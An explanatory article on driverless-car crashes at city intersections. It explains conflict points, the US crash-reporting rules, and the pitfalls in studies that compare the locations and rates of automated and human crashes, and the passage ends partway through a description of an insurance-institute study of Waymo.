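# Driverless cars at city intersections: conflict points, rear-end collisions and what the crash reports show

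## Why intersections concentrate conflicts, and how driverless crashes are reported

In a driverless car, hardware and software do all of the driving, with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies now run these cars in city traffic, mostly as taxis. A large share of the crashes the companies report happen at intersections, and very often another vehicle has hit the driverless car from behind.

Crash reports alone can't establish that driverless cars struggle at intersections. City driving is full of intersections, and human drivers often crash there too, so a fleet could have most of its crashes at intersections and still crash less often per crossing than people do. Counting crashes by location also groups together cars that did very different things, such as one that turned across oncoming traffic and one that was hit while stopped at a red light.

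### What the car is doing

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, classifies driving automation on a scale from the engineering society SAE. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. This definition covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the system steers and controls speed, but the human must stay fully engaged. At Level 3, the human may disengage but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over within set limits, such as a mapped set of city streets in tolerable weather. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

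The definition of an ADS doesn't depend on whether an employee sits behind the wheel, so a Level 4 car being tested with a safety driver falls under the same rules as an empty one. Driverless operation means only Level 4 operation with nobody in the driver's seat.

A typical driverless system repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist", and works out what the traffic lights are showing. Prediction software then estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possibilities, each with a probability, such as an oncoming car going straight or slowing and turning. Planning software compares possible paths and speeds for the driverless car and picks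 one that avoids where the objects are likely to be, obeys the traffic rules and still makes progress. Controllers convert the choice into steering, throttle and braking. Some developers train a single neural network to cover several of these steps.

Errors can occur at any point in that loop. A parked truck may hide a pedestrian from the sensors (occlusion). The software may predict an oncoming car's turn wrongly even when the sensors have a perfect view of it. A lawful, cautious plan can still surprise the driver behind, which traffic researchers call an expectancy violation.

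### Counting the conflict points

Long before driverless cars existed, road engineers described the danger of intersections in terms of conflict points, the spots where the paths of two road users cross, merge or split. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's *C62 Guidance* treats every conflict point as a potential crash, because one road user has to act to avoid the other, and as a potential delay, because they often do so by braking.

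At a four-way intersection where traffic keeps to the right and each leg has one lane in and one lane out, drivers from each leg can turn left, go straight or turn right. This makes 4 × 3 = 12 movements.

On each of the four approaches, traffic starts in one lane and splits at two points, one where right-turning vehicles leave the straight path and one where left-turning vehicles leave it. This makes 8 diverging points. Each exit receives three streams of traffic, one going straight, one turning left and one turning right, which merge into a single lane at two points. The four exits therefore have 8 merging points.

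Right turns create no crossing points because they stay close to the corner. The two straight north–south streams each cross the two straight east–west streams, which makes 4 points. A driver who comes from the south and turns left crosses the straight traffic from the west, then the oncoming traffic from the north, and merges with the traffic from the east. Each of the four left turns therefore crosses two straight streams, which adds 8 points. Left-turners from neighbouring legs also cross one another, which adds 4 more. (Left-turners from opposite legs can pass in front of each other without their paths touching.) That makes 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 crossing points, and the merging and diverging points bring the total to 32. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the same split.

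Twelve of those sixteen crossings involve a left turn, so designers who want a safer intersection often start by moving the left turns elsewhere. NCDOT counts 24 conflict points, 10 of them crossings, in a "jughandle", where drivers turning left leave the main road to the right and use a side ramp.

A three-way or T-shaped intersection has only six movements. Each approach splits once and each exit has one join, so there are 3 diverging and 3 merging points. The two left turns cross each other, and both cross the same straight stream, which adds 3 crossing points. A single-lane roundabout has one merge at each entry and one split at each exit.

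| Layout, single-lane approaches | Diverging | Merging | Crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way intersection | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Three-way intersection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Four-way roundabout | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Pedestrians add more conflicts. Each crosswalk at a four-way intersection has four, one with traffic entering the intersection on that leg and three with traffic leaving on it (straight from the far side, and turning left and right from the cross street). FHWA therefore counts 16 for the whole intersection. Each leg of a single-lane roundabout has two, one with entering vehicles and one with exiting vehicles. Every extra lane a pedestrian must cross adds another conflict.

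Conflicts involving cyclists are harder to count because cyclists can choose how to ride through an intersection. National Academies' *Roundabouts* (2010), a design guide for American engineers, describes the "right hook", in which a driver turns right across the path of a cyclist going straight along the right edge of the road. Cyclists who merge into the traffic lane beforehand avoid that conflict but face a merging one, at a place they can choose. Those who use the crosswalk face the same conflicts as pedestrians, but at a higher speed.

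### Why crossings do the worst damage

Conflict points differ in ways that a simple count leaves out. The National Academies guide weights each one by how much traffic uses it, the speed and angle at which the streams meet, and how well the people in them can withstand a collision. To account for traffic, it multiplies the volumes of the two streams. If 100 cars an hour turn left across 600 oncoming cars, the product is 60,000, and doubling both streams raises it to 240,000. The product measures the opportunity for conflict and is not a forecast of crashes.

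The angle between two vehicles' paths affects the severity of a crash because it changes their relative speed. For two vehicles at speeds v₁ and v₂ whose directions differ by an angle θ, the relative speed is √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos θ). A car doing 30 mph that hits one doing 20 mph in the same direction has a relative speed of 10 mph. Two cars doing 30 mph have a relative speed of about 42 mph if they meet at a right angle and 60 mph if they meet head-on. Since the energy of a collision grows with the square of the relative speed, the right-angle crash involves roughly eighteen times as much energy as the 10 mph rear-end collision, for cars of equal weight.

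Collisions also differ in which part of the car is hit. In a rear-end collision, the front of one vehicle hits the back of another, and these are the best-protected parts of both. At a crossing point, the front of one often hits the door of the other. The National Academies guide accordingly ranks crossing conflicts as the most severe and queuing conflicts, in which a vehicle runs into the back of a waiting line, as typically the least severe. A queuing conflict can still be severe if the driver never brakes and hits a stopped car at full speed.

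Fatal crashes fit the ranking. Right-angle collisions made up 40% of fatal intersection crashes, left-turn collisions 20% and pedestrian deaths 15%, according to FHWA (2024) slides on pedestrian safety. The slides were for a Florida audience, so the figures may describe Florida rather than the whole country.

Better evidence comes from intersections where engineers removed the crossing points. The National Academies guide reports a before-and-after study of 55 American intersections that became roundabouts. All crashes fell by 35%, and crashes with a definite injury or a death fell by 76%. At the nine sites that previously had traffic signals, the falls were 48% and 78%. This is about what one would expect if crossing points cause most of the serious harm, but roundabouts also slow traffic, which may explain part of the fall. FHWA's *Roundabouts*, the earlier edition of the guide, also warns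 that authorities tend to build roundabouts at problem intersections, so some of the fall may have happened anyway.

In the same study, conversion made no detectable difference at ten intersections that had stop signs on every leg, even though it removes every crossing point. The sample is small, but speeds at the crossing points are already low where everyone has to stop, so speed seems to matter more than geometry.

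### Signals, stop signs and turns

The figure of 32 conflict points does not account for traffic control. Signals keep conflicting streams apart in time, and separate turning lanes keep them apart in space, but neither removes the conflict points, so safety still depends on everyone obeying the rules. According to the National Academies guide, the most severe crashes at signals happen when someone disobeys, as when a driver runs a red light into cross traffic that has a green.

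Left turns are either protected or permissive. During a protected turn, the driver has a green arrow and no other traffic or pedestrian movement has the right of way across that path. During a permissive turn, the driver has a plain green light or a flashing yellow arrow and must wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. Many signals give both in one cycle, which *Appendix A Traffic Control Fact Sheets* calls protected/permitted phasing. To make a permissive turn, a driver, human or automated, must judge the speed and distance of each oncoming vehicle, guess whether it will slow, find a long enough gap, and check that the crosswalk at the far end is clear. A human concentrating on the gap may never look at the crosswalk, which the National Academies guide calls a significant risk for pedestrians.

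A driver turning right on red, which is legal in most of the United States and Canada, looks left for a gap in the cross traffic and can miss a pedestrian stepping out from the right. Some drivers also creep into the crosswalk for a better view, so pedestrians have to walk in front of the car or behind it.

At an all-way stop (a four-way stop if the intersection has four legs), every driver must stop. In the US, the first to arrive usually goes first, and the driver on the right goes first in a tie. Drivers work out much of this through small signals, such as a wave or a slight roll forward. Crashes with pedestrians are generally less severe there because everyone starts from rest or nearly so. The danger is greater on the far side of the intersection, where cars are already accelerating. Many drivers also roll through the stop sign once they see no other vehicle coming. At a two-way stop,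 only the minor road has stop signs. A driver waiting there must cross or join traffic that doesn't have to stop, and tends to watch little besides that traffic.

### Measuring a near miss

Crashes are rare enough that researchers also study close calls, and two measures come up repeatedly.

Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or path. For one vehicle behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car at 30 mph covers 44 feet a second. If a stopped car is 88 feet ahead, the time to collision is 88 ÷ 44 = 2 seconds, within which the driver has to notice, react and brake. The measure misses the risk when one car closely follows another at the same speed. The closing speed is then zero, so the formula gives no finite answer until the leading car brakes, however small the gap.

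When two road users' paths cross, post-encroachment time is the interval between one leaving the crossing point and the other arriving there. If a left-turning car's rear bumper clears that point 4.0 seconds after the turn began and an oncoming car reaches it at 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Observers measure it from what actually happened, so unlike time to collision, it involves no assumption about what anyone would have done next. But for the same reason, it can make a near-collision look less dangerous than it was, because the interval gets longer if the oncoming driver brakes hard to let the turning car through.

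### The human baseline

Claims about driverless cars at intersections need a comparison with human drivers. The U.S. Department of Transportation has put intersections at about one-quarter of American traffic deaths and roughly half of all traffic injuries, averaged over several years up to the mid-2010s. The gap suggests that fatal crashes are more likely than injury crashes to happen away from intersections, where speeds are often higher. Both figures are national and include rural highways and freeways. A taxi fleet that works downtown streets would meet far more intersections per mile than the average American driver, so even an ordinary human driver on the same streets would have a larger share of crashes at intersections. The figures also don't give the intersection share of all crashes, most of which injure nobody, and minor crashes make up much of what driverless fleets report.

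### Two streams of reports

Nearly everything the public knows about individual driverless car crashes comes from reports that the companies themselves file under two sets of rules, one state and one federal.

California has the older reporting rule. Since 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies with a permit to test or deploy automated cars to report collisions on a form called OL 316, even if the only damage is a scratched bumper. The company marks whether the car was moving or stopped and whether it was in autonomous mode, and adds a short written account.

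Federal reporting requirements began in June 2021 with NHTSA's Standing General Order, which applies nationwide but only to the companies it names, 106 of them by the spring of 2026. At first the threshold was about as low as California's. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), a company had to report any crash that caused property damage or injury if the ADS had been in use within 30 seconds of it. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed over control just before impact.

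The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, changed which crashes companies must report. A company now has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys in any vehicle, any vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user", a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, for which the amendment added a threshold of $1,000 in expected property damage. Below that threshold, the company must still report a crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

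So the order now treats the same small dent differently depending on who hit whom:

| What happens | California, form OL 316 | Federal, 2021 to June 2025 | Federal, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car taps a waiting driverless car; $600 damage, nobody hurt | Report | Report | No report |
| A driverless car taps a waiting car; $600 damage, nobody hurt | Report | Report | Monthly report |
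| Another car hits a driverless car; $4,000 damage, nobody hurt | Report | Report | Monthly report |
| Another car hits a driverless car, which needs a tow | Report | Report | Report within five days |

NHTSA intended the limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car, because "fender bender" reports had seldom given it anything to act on. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice on the order's renewal, the agency concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is standing still, and says it relies on more severe cases, consumer complaints and the press to reveal such problems. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but for researchers studying rear-end collisions it removes the mildest cases and creates a break in the data series at June 2025. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place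 Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected to the exclusion and said the new version did little about companies that underreport.

Under the federal definition, a driverless car is involved in a crash if its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to it, even if the car itself hit nothing. For example, if a driverless car brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the company may have to report the crash.

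The amended order runs for three years from April 2025. It also needs approval from the White House budget office, which reviews federal paperwork requirements and last approved this one in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for another three years. It had received fourteen comments, most of them supportive with suggested changes, and decided to keep the order unchanged. The agency also plans to make it a permanent regulation. In its paperwork estimate, NHTSA expected about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, including 2,810 under the five-day rule. It had received reports of 130 ADS crashes in the order's first ten months, to May 2022.

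A federal report identifies the company and the vehicle and gives the month, the type of road, the surface conditions, what the car was doing before the crash, what it collided with, the worst injury alleged and the areas of damage, followed by a written narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. At intersections, the narrative matters most of the three because the form has no field for signal timing or phasing. Commenters suggested adding that sort of detail in 2026, but NHTSA declined because it judged that the burden outweighed the value for finding defects. Readers can therefore learn only from the narrative whether a turn was protected or permissive, or who had the green light.

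NHTSA's public data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, describes other weaknesses in the reports. A company must report a crash once it receives notice of it, whether or not it has verified the facts, so first versions can be incomplete or wrong. One crash can also generate several reports, so a tally of reports may count the same crash more than once. Reports on driverless cars are still fuller than those on Level 2 cars, because driverless cars record a great deal about their own crashes. The manufacturer of a Level 2 car may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

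Companies do not have to report how far their cars have driven or how many they operate. In 2026, commenters asked for mileage to be included, and NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The federal reports can therefore supply the crash count for a crash rate, but researchers have to get the mileage from figures that companies publish themselves or file with a state.

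## Where reported Level 4 crashes happen: the studies that count them

The claim that driverless cars struggle at intersections rests largely on counts by several research groups, which sorted the companies' crash reports by location. Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison report the starkest contrast in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, which compares 555 crashes of automated cars with 39,270 crashes of human drivers. Intersections accounted for 68.5% of the automated cars' crashes and 34.9% of the human drivers' crashes.

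The researchers conclude that intersections are much more challenging for automated cars than for people, "despite likely differences in exposure". But earlier in the report they correctly concede that differences of this kind give no information about how safe the cars are, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

### Which crashes went into the comparison

For the automated cars, the researchers combined California's crash reports from 2014 to 2023 with federal reports from 2021 to 2023, then removed duplicates and crashes in which a human was driving. They kept only the two companies with the most crashes, Waymo (owned by Alphabet) and Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary that later closed), partly because each company writes its crash narratives in its own style. All the cars were Level 4, but many had a safety driver on board and so were not driverless.

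The human crashes come from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police reports, for 2016 to 2021. When weighted, the 39,270 records represent about 4.7 million crashes. To make this set more comparable to the automated one, the researchers kept only urban crashes in 13 western states. The match is still loose because the set includes urban freeways and suburban arterials from Arizona to Alaska, whereas Waymo and Cruise drove almost only on city streets in those years, many of them in San Francisco. Andriola and colleagues explain that databases with exact locations lacked the ready-made event sequences they needed for the rest of their analysis. Their choice may be reasonable for studying how crashes unfold, but it weakens any comparison of where they happen.

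The two sets also have different reporting thresholds. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of fifteen recommendations for comparing automated and human crash records, cites national estimates that police learn of fewer than half of the human crashes that cause injury or damage. Even among injury crashes, about a third go unreported. The companies, however, had to report any damage. In one narrative from the Wisconsin set, a passenger car moving at about 3 mph touched the rear bumper of a Waymo car that was waiting to turn right on red. Two human drivers probably wouldn't have reported it. Bumps like this happen where cars queue, which in a city is mostly at intersections, so the lower threshold probably raises the share of automated-car crashes recorded at intersections as well as the total count.

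It also makes injury rates harder to compare. Someone was hurt in 36% of crashes in the human data but in 11.6% of the automated ones (14.5% elsewhere in the same report). Automated cars may have less severe crashes, or the human data may leave out minor ones.

### A share is not a rate

Suppose a car crosses n intersections per mile, has p crashes per crossing, and has q crashes per mile on the road in between. Over many miles, the ratio of its crashes at intersections to its crashes elsewhere will be np/q. In the Wisconsin figures, this ratio is 68.5 ÷ 31.5 ≈ 2.2 for automated cars and 34.9 ÷ 65.1 ≈ 0.54 for human drivers, which makes it about four times as high for the automated cars.

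A higher p, a higher n or a lower q would explain this equally well. When people say the cars struggle at intersections, they mean that p is higher. A lower q would mean that the cars were unusually good at driving between intersections.

The invented numbers below illustrate how much exposure alone can affect where crashes happen. Every driver covers 10 million miles. In the first two columns, the drivers are equally safe, each with one crash per 5 million crossings and one per million miles elsewhere. In the last column, the robotaxi crashes at half those rates.

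| | Human drivers, mixed roads | Robotaxi, equally safe | Robotaxi, twice as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections per mile | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes at intersections | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Crashes elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Share at intersections | 33% | 67% | 67% |

These shares almost exactly match those in the Wisconsin study, and they arise without any difference in skill. Halving the robotaxi's crash rate doesn't change its share. A fourfold difference in intersections per mile is plausible, since a mile of downtown grid can easily have ten intersections and a mile of freeway has none. But the study doesn't count crossings for either group, and some of the gap could still come from a real weakness.

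Some evidence supports a lower q. Single-vehicle crashes made up 28.7% of the crashes involving human drivers but only 6.6% of those involving automated cars. In 71% of the human drivers' single-vehicle crashes, the vehicle ran off the road, so these account for about a fifth of all their crashes. If none of these happened at an intersection, leaving them out would raise the share of human drivers' crashes that happen at intersections from 35% to about 44%. To that extent, automated cars have a high share of their crashes at intersections because they seldom run off the road elsewhere.

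For this reason, Scanlon and colleagues recommend reporting incidents per unit of exposure, with crash counts and exposure drawn from the same kinds of roads and conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports as a way to spot safety events and ranks exposure-adjusted studies above them as comparative evidence. It warns, though, that a poorly chosen human benchmark can make those studies unreliable too. Per-mile rates are available for Waymo, and they show a different pattern from the shares.

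### What kinds of crash they were

The Wisconsin researchers turned each crash narrative into a sequence drawn from 52 possible events. In a typical sequence, the automated car starts a right turn, stops and yields, then another vehicle hits it.

They then measured the difference between any two crashes by edit distance, the minimum total weight of the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Inserting or deleting an event has a weight of 1, and replacing one has a weight of 2. For example, adding "starts a right turn" and "yields" to a crash with only two events, "stops" and "hit by other vehicle", turns it into the right-turn crash above, a distance of 2. Replacing "stops" with "slows down" in the two-event crash also gives a distance of 2. The method therefore treats slowing down as no closer to stopping than to any other event, and the results depend a good deal on the words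 the coders chose.

The researchers used the distances between each pair of crashes to group them by k-medoids. This method picks a few real crashes as centres, assigns every other crash to the nearest one, and swaps the centres until the total distance is as small as possible. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), where a is a crash's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high average means the clusters are well separated. This gave 13 clusters for the automated cars and 16 for the human drivers, whose crashes had a separate set of 123 event codes. The researchers then matched the two sets of clusters by judgement to form twelve groups.

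The counts below follow from the figures they print for each cluster.

| What happened to the automated car | Crashes | At intersections | Nearest human group, at intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had stopped when another vehicle hit it | 106 | 72% | 42% |
| Various or unclear contact | 86 | 67% | 35% |
| Was slowing when another vehicle hit it | 68 | 77% | 15% |
| Lane change by either vehicle | 61 | Under half | Under half |
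| Left turn or merge | 42 | 92% | 60% |
| Hit an object | 41 | 16% | 30% |
| Another vehicle crossed its path | 36 | 100% | 89% |
| Right turn | 34 | 100% | 65% |
| Both vehicles had stopped, then the one behind moved | 31 | 96% | No such group |
| Braked for a vehicle changing lanes ahead and was hit from behind | 22 | Not given | No such group |
| Collision with a parked vehicle | 17 | Under half | Under half |
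| Sideswipe on a narrow street | 11 | 25% | No such group |

Stopping and slowing are the two largest well-defined groups, with 174 crashes between them, or 31% of the total, and the automated car was usually the one struck. Andriola and colleagues take the high share of these crashes at intersections as a sign that the companies' algorithms need work. They may be right, but a car hit while waiting at a red light was where it should have been, so the crash's location isn't evidence against the software.

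The gap between the last two columns is widest for cars that were slowing down, 77% against 15%. This fits a difference in exposure fairly well, because city drivers slow down mainly for intersections, while drivers on freeways and arterials also slow for queues, exits and merging traffic. A defect in how driverless cars handle intersections would be unlikely to show up most strongly in crashes where the other vehicle hit them.

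Automated cars and human drivers also had different types of turning crashes. For automated cars, 89% of crashes in the right-turn group and 83% in the left-turn group were rear-end collisions, while human drivers mostly had angle collisions with a vehicle coming from another direction. The researchers attribute part of this difference to caution or hesitation by the automated cars.

### At an intersection, or because of one

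A count of crashes by location shows how many happened at intersections, but not how many involved conflicts that exist only there. To separate the two, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, assigned each crash to one of the 36 scenarios in an NHTSA scheme that describes what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. They started with 615 California reports from April 2018 to January 2024 and kept the 322 in which the car was in autonomous mode and there were two parties. Their automatic rules for assigning scenarios matched manual checks in 98% of cases.

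Of the 322 crashes, 199 (62%) happened in an intersection area, but only 17 (5%) were what the researchers call "intersection scenarios", in which vehicles travelling in different directions move across or into each other's paths. These were seven straight crossings, seven left turns across a vehicle from the side, two left turns across an oncoming vehicle and one left turn into another vehicle's path.

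Rear-end collisions, across five scenarios, made up 59% of the 322 crashes. In 105 crashes, or 33% of the total, the lead vehicle was stopped. Over half of the crashes happened on the approach to an intersection, where vehicles queue. Only 11% happened in the middle, where traffic streams cross at the conflict points that make intersections dangerous.

However, about 40% of the 17 crossing crashes left the automated car with moderate or severe damage, compared with about 17% of all 322 crashes. The sample is tiny, but the difference is consistent with what road engineers would predict from the angles and speeds involved. These 17 crashes are a better place to start looking for serious harm at intersections than the 105.

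A later count covers about three times as many California reports. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to answer 25 set questions about every California report up to March 2026 that they could download. The model left an answer blank when its confidence was below 50%. About 54% of the crashes involved an intersection. The largest class, at 27%, was a stopped automated car hit from behind. Another 19% were side-on conflicts at intersections, 16% were lane changes or merges, and 22% were ambiguous or fitted no class.

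Side-on conflicts are far more common here than in the 2025 study. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the categories differ and Alam and colleagues also included crashes in which a human was driving the automated car. Their data is also messier, with inconsistent details of the vehicles' movements extracted from 71% of reports, mostly because the report contained contradictions or the software misread it.

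Alam and colleagues found that the other vehicle's speed was missing from 88% of reports. The automated car's speed and lane were each missing from 76%, even though the car records its speed. Without this information, nobody can work out from the reports how hard a car braked or how much warning the driver behind had. The other road user was reported to be at fault in 83% of cases and the automated car in 14%. Because the companies write the reports, Alam and colleagues rightly treat these figures as allegations.

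*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) used federal reports from the whole country and found a lower share than any of these.

| Study | Crashes counted | Years | Share at intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriola and colleagues | 555, Waymo and Cruise, autonomous mode | 2014–2023 | 68.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 322, California, autonomous mode, two parties | 2018–January 2024 | 62% |
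| Alam and colleagues | 970, California, any mode | 2014–March 2026 | 54% |
| Palit and colleagues | The Level 4 cluster in national reports | 2021–July 2024 | 47% |

The four studies draw on overlapping reports from the same few companies, so they don't independently confirm one another. The share of crashes they place at intersections varies by more than twenty percentage points, depending on which crashes the researchers included and how far along the road they counted as part of the intersection.

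### Reading causes into clusters

The researchers who reported the 47% figure draw the strongest conclusion from it, writing that it shows Level 4 cars still struggle in mixed traffic with many conflict points. They started with 2,703 federal reports on Level 2 and Level 4 vehicles. Cleaning left 2,380 records with 31 fields each, which they sorted into four clusters by k-means. Like k-medoids, this method assigns each record to the nearest of several centres, but each centre is the average of the records assigned to it. One cluster consisted mainly of Level 4 cars on city streets, with an average speed limit of 28 mph. The other three consisted mainly of Level 2 vehicles, many of them Teslas on freeways.

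Only numbers can be averaged, and most of the fields contain words, so Palit and colleagues gave each category a number. Suppose the software numbers the road types alphabetically, with freeway as 0, intersection as 1, parking lot as 2 and street as 3. A street is then three times as far from a freeway as from a parking lot, and the average of a freeway crash and a parking-lot crash is an intersection crash. These distances and averages are meaningless. Fields with many categories also count for more, because their numbers can be further apart, unless they are rescaled first. The usual remedy is to give each category its own yes-or-no column, which the researchers did for the next stage of their analysis but not for this one.

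The Level 4 cluster probably still reflects a real difference, since reports on city robotaxis and freeway Teslas differ in so many fields that even a crude method would separate them. If so, the cluster mostly reflects where the two kinds of vehicle drive.

In the same cluster, 40% of the automated cars had stopped before the crash, but the field for pre-crash movement doesn't show whether a stop was lawful or mistaken. The researchers suggest that the stops might point to problems with how the cars recognise the road or their surroundings. That might be true in some cases, such as when a car stops for an obstacle that isn't there, but a car that stops at a red light has recognised its surroundings correctly. Li and colleagues found that the most common pattern among crashes with a stopped lead vehicle was an automated car waiting at a traffic signal.

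For the next stage, the researchers looked for rules of the form "if A, then B" within each cluster, a technique called association rule mining. Three measures describe a rule:

- Support is the share of all records that have both A and B.
- Confidence is the share of records with A that also have B.
- Lift is the confidence divided by the overall share of records with B.

In a hypothetical set of 100 crashes, 50 happened at intersections. The automated car was hit from behind in 40 of the 100, and 30 of those 40 were at intersections. The rule "hit from behind, so at an intersection" has a support of 30 ÷ 100 = 30%, a confidence of 30 ÷ 40 = 75% and a lift of 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5. A lift of 1 would mean that being hit from behind had no connection with being at an intersection.

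The researchers found 1,472 rules in the Level 4 cluster that passed their thresholds and discussed the ten with the highest lift. The top three connect Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, with Toyota vehicles, at a lift of 13.26. Zoox used Toyotas as test cars, so these rules reflect who owned which vehicle. Another rule connects damage to the front of the other vehicle with damage to the rear of the automated car, which roughly describes any rear-end collision. Jaguars made up most of Waymo's fleet, and a common car will turn up in many crashes, but the researchers conclude that the automated systems in Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions.

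Ranking by lift makes results like these likely, because rules that end in rare categories can reach higher values. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a rule's lift can't exceed 1 divided by the share of records with B. Since 47% of the cluster's crashes were at intersections, a rule that ends in "at an intersection" can't have a lift above about 2.1. Yet the paper reports a lift of 9.20 for one such rule in its top ten, about Cruise cars with rear damage. With the rule's stated confidence of 94%, that lift would require only about 10% of the crashes to have happened at intersections. Either the lift or the 47% is wrong, or the two come from different sets of records.

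### Turning, dawn and dusk

An older study, Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), tried to account for differences in driving conditions by pairing each of 548 crashes of Level 4 cars in California with five crashes of human drivers. It matched them by day of the week, time of day and location, using similar roads within five miles when it couldn't match the location itself. The two odds ratios that attracted attention were 1.99 for turning (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.78) and 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79). The abstract presents these ratios as meaning that such crashes happen about two and five times as often with automated cars.

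But the study can't show that a Level 4 car is more likely than a human driver to crash when turning, because every record in it is a crash. It can only show that a Level 4 crash is more likely to involve a turn. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 10 turning crashes and 90 others, and driverless cars have 5 turning crashes and 20 others. The odds that a crash involves a turn are 10 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.11 for human drivers and 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 for driverless cars. The odds ratio is 2.25, although the driverless cars had half as many turning crashes.

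The researchers also found odds ratios well below 1 for rain and for driving straight ahead, and concluded that Level 4 cars are generally safer in most scenarios. That doesn't follow either, because a fleet that stays parked in heavy rain will have few crashes in the rain.

The dawn and dusk result is the less reliable of the two. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that 2.6% of the 548 Level 4 crashes, about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of all the human crashes they collected. Before matching, then, the Level 4 share was the smaller one, the opposite of the matched result. Matching can legitimately reverse a raw difference, but the researchers matched on time of day, so a Level 4 crash at dusk should mostly have been compared with human crashes at dusk. Any remaining difference must come from the season, loose matching or how the two kinds of report record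 the light. For turning, the raw shares were nearly the same, at 10.8% and 10.5%.

The supplement's figures can also be used to work out crash rates for automated cars and human drivers, but the two rates cover different kinds of crash. In California in 2022, automated cars had 150 reported crashes in just under 6 million miles, or about 25 per million. Human drivers had about 0.5 per million miles in 2019. (The supplement prints a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The automated cars' rate is nearly fifty times as high, but it includes any crash with damage, while the human rate includes only crashes with an injury or a death. Abdel-Aty and Ding say that a direct comparison isn't viable because exposure and fleet sizes are so unequal.

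In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the amount of data but said that the statistical approach "blurs the specific problems". Knowing that a car was turning doesn't tell us whether it misjudged a gap, waited too long or did nothing wrong. The study's researchers concede part of this and suggest that future work include who had the right of way.

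In Abdel-Aty and Ding's full dataset, human crashes happened most often at intersections, and Level 4 crashes most often on the streets between them. Two years later, Andriola and colleagues found the reverse, using many of the same company reports. The two studies took their human crashes from different databases, which may explain much of the disagreement. Abdel-Aty and Ding also worked out the type of road from map coordinates, so a car hit sixty feet short of a stop line could easily count as a street crash. Li and colleagues, who include the approaches, would count it as an intersection crash.

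## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, so nearly all the evidence on rates is about Waymo.

The most useful study from outside Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

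### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and Cruise both reported every Cruise crash. Removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then read the narratives and dropped 239 incidents, some for more than one reason. A human was driving in 107, 88 happened away from public roads, and 76 weren't really crashes, such as when a parking gate came down on a car. Two more had no usable narrative, which left 736.

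Most of the 736 crashes were too minor to compare with police records of human crashes. A light tap can break an expensive sensor, so a damage threshold wouldn't have filtered these out. The researchers instead asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash if an air bag had deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged a police report unlikely. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

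They judged 80 crashes to be police-reportable, 79 to be possibly reportable and 577 not to be reportable. To be cautious, they counted the possible cases as reportable, which brought the total to 159 crashes, or 22%. The low figure is plausible, since Waymo estimates on its safety page that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more.

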